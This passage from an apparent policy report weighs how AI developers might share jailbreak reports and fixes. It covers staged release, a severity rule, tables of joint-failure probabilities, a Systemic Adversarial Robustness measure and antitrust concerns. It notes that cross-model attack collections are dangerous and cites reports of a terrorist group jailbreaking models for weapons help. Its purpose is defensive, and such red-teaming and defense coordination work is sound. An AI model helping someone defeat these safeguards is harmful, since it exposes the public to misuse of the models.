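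Money may be better spent on searching for flaws than on new sharing channels. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank ways to improve AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, while specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming, though the rankings came from the experts they consulted.

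AI developers do fund their own red teams and bounties, but the Forum has no known contribution rule.

### Releasing shared fixes in stages

When developers share a fix, they can install it in stages. The supplier would send it to one company, which would first run it on live traffic, only recording what it would have blocked. If the results looked right, that company would switch it on and a second company would start the same test. The rest would follow a few days later, keeping their existing defenses in the meantime.

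CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its threat updates after the crash of July 2024. Staged release is good at revealing faults that cause visible trouble, such as needless refusals, which users complain about. Missed attacks usually go unnoticed, so a red team would have to attack the fix at each stage.

If the stages let the supplier correct half of the failures before general release, the shared fix fails 5% of the time instead of 10%, and joint failure drops from 24.4% to 20.2%. That is slightly below the 21.2% for developers working in isolation, but still above the figure for separate fixes, because everyone still ends up with the same fix.

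The last company in line stays exposed the longest. Rotating the order would spread that burden, but a company under active attack should be able to go first. The Frontier Model Forum plans to distribute safety tools but has not said whether it would do so in stages.

### Measuring the whole pool

None of these arrangements would show developers whether their defenses were becoming more alike. A neutral body would have to attack all their models, count how many different attacks it needs to defeat every model, and publish the trend. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is one such measure.

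Suppose that in a year the average model's failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the number of attacks needed to defeat all six models falls from four to two. The models are then safer on average but easier to defeat as a group. The developers could respond by switching to separate training files or trying a different kind of defense.

The body would have to publish both figures, because the count is hard to interpret alone. The testers should also put in the same effort every year and keep their attacks secret. Their collection of attacks would be dangerous, since anyone who stole it would have ones that work on every leading model.

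Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Those figures would be useful but wouldn't show how many attacks work on several models. The British and American government institutes already test models from more than one company, so they could probably count these attacks, but neither is known to do so.

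A clearinghouse could build on the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, which has handled reports of software flaws and arranged fixes among vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center. The tool will work only if AI developers choose to take part.

### How the arrangements compare

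The figures below continue the two-developer example. They assume that separately built fixes fail independently, which is optimistic.

| Arrangement | Coverage of each developer | Joint failure | Any-developer failure | Delay | Known use by AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 54.0% | 21.2% | 70.8% | Until each developer finds the attack itself | None needed |
| One shared fix at once | 75.6% | 24.4% | 24.4% | Shortest | The Forum's exchanges may include some |
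| Attack reports only | 75.6% | 16.8% | 32.0% | Until each developer builds a fix | The Forum, in part |
| Own fix first, then exchange | 83.2% | 16.8% | 16.8% | As above, then until the deadline for the rest of the gain | None |
| Different training data | 75.6% | 16.8%, or more if files overlap | 32.0%, or less if files overlap | Until each developer trains on its file | None |
| Different methods | 75.6% | 16.0% to 16.8% | 32.0% to 32.8% | Longest where a method is new to a company | Only within companies |
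| Reports, with more search | 81.9% | 9.9% | 26.3% | As for reports | Red teams and bounties, but no contribution rule |
| Shared fix in stages | 79.8% | 20.2% | 20.2% | Days or weeks for the last company | None |
| Measuring the pool | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect | None | None |

Building defenses separately and then exchanging fixes does well on every measure except delay. Adding more search lowers all three failure rates to 9.9%: the rate at which each developer fails, the rate at which both fail together, and the rate at which at least one fails.

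Search matters so much here because there are only two developers. With six, the chance that none of them finds an attack is 0.4%, so most joint failures under a shared fix happen because the fix fails, and building separate fixes matters more.

### Withholding a fix that works

The strongest objection to keeping defenses separate is that people may be harmed while another company has a working fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning. A slightly lower chance that defenses will fail together next year doesn't justify leaving such a group with a working jailbreak today.

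Developers can share a fix immediately and build separate ones afterward. Suppose developer A has a fix ready on the day it reports an attack. Developer B can install A's fix in one day or build its own in 21. Attackers can get past each fix with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The table shows how many days in the following year the attack, or a variation of it, is expected to work.

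| What the developers do | Works on B | Works on both | Works on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares only the report | 55 | 6 | 86 |
| B installs A's fix and keeps it | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| B installs A's fix, then replaces it with its own | 37 | 6 | 68 |
| B installs A's fix, then both run both fixes | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Sharing the fix immediately spares B 18 days of exposure. If B later replaces the shared fix with its own, joint failure falls to what it would have been with reports alone, but an attacker who can use either model benefits. B can avoid this by keeping A's fix and adding its own, so developers should replace a shared fix only if the two fixes interfere with each other or block too many legitimate requests.

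Developers can't do this for every jailbreak, because it takes two teams' work and each extra fix causes more refusals. A severity rule would reserve it for the worst ones. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework could supply the ratings for cyberattacks, though developers would need another scale for biology and chemistry. No AI body is known to have such a rule, but it might look like this:

| Rating | What the finder sends | What recipients do |
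|---|---|---|
| Critical | The report and the fix, immediately | Install the fix, and build their own within 60 days |
| Between critical and low | The report immediately, and the fix after two weeks | Build their own, then exchange |
| Low | The report | Decide whether to act |

For a critical jailbreak, each recipient could apply Avizienis's isolation rules. One team would install the shared fix, while another would write its own from the report without seeing how the shared one works. A company with too few people for two teams would keep the shared fix, which is better than having none.

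The rule is most likely to fail by letting temporary fixes become permanent. Once the emergency is over, a busy team has little reason to build a second defense against an attack it already blocks. If B never builds its own, the attack works on both models for an expected 37 days instead of six. To discourage this, the exchange could publish how many temporary fixes each company has failed to supplement with its own defense. This would be a better penalty than giving each shared fix an expiry date, because switching off a working safeguard over a missed deadline would be reckless.

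Developers might also exaggerate ratings to get fixes sooner. The exchange should tolerate some exaggeration, because sharing a fix unnecessarily does less damage than underrating a critical jailbreak. Any recipient under active attack should get the fix immediately, whatever the rating.

### Reports, common safeguards and competition law

Competition law probably treats an exchange of attack reports more leniently than an agreement on a common safeguard, but this is an inference from how the two affect competition. A company that receives a report still decides for itself how to respond. Companies that agree to use the same safeguard stop competing over how well they block attackers and how rarely they refuse legitimate customers. They may also shut out firms that sell alternatives.

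A shared fix that each company can decline, change or add to restricts competition much less than a compulsory one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's antitrust exemption covers help with mitigation as well as reports, so the difference between sharing reports and adopting common safeguards matters most for biological and chemical jailbreaks, and for all sharing if the Act lapses. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to ensure antitrust compliance, but it doesn't explain in its public documents which kinds of sharing it considers anticompetitive.

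Some ways of keeping defenses different could also cause legal trouble. If competitors assign each other methods, a court might ask whether they are dividing up a field of research. An agreement not to share a working fix for two weeks could look worse than sharing it, because customers would have a less safe product in the meantime. Developers would face less legal risk if the coordinator only recommended the delay and any company could still send its fix to another immediately.
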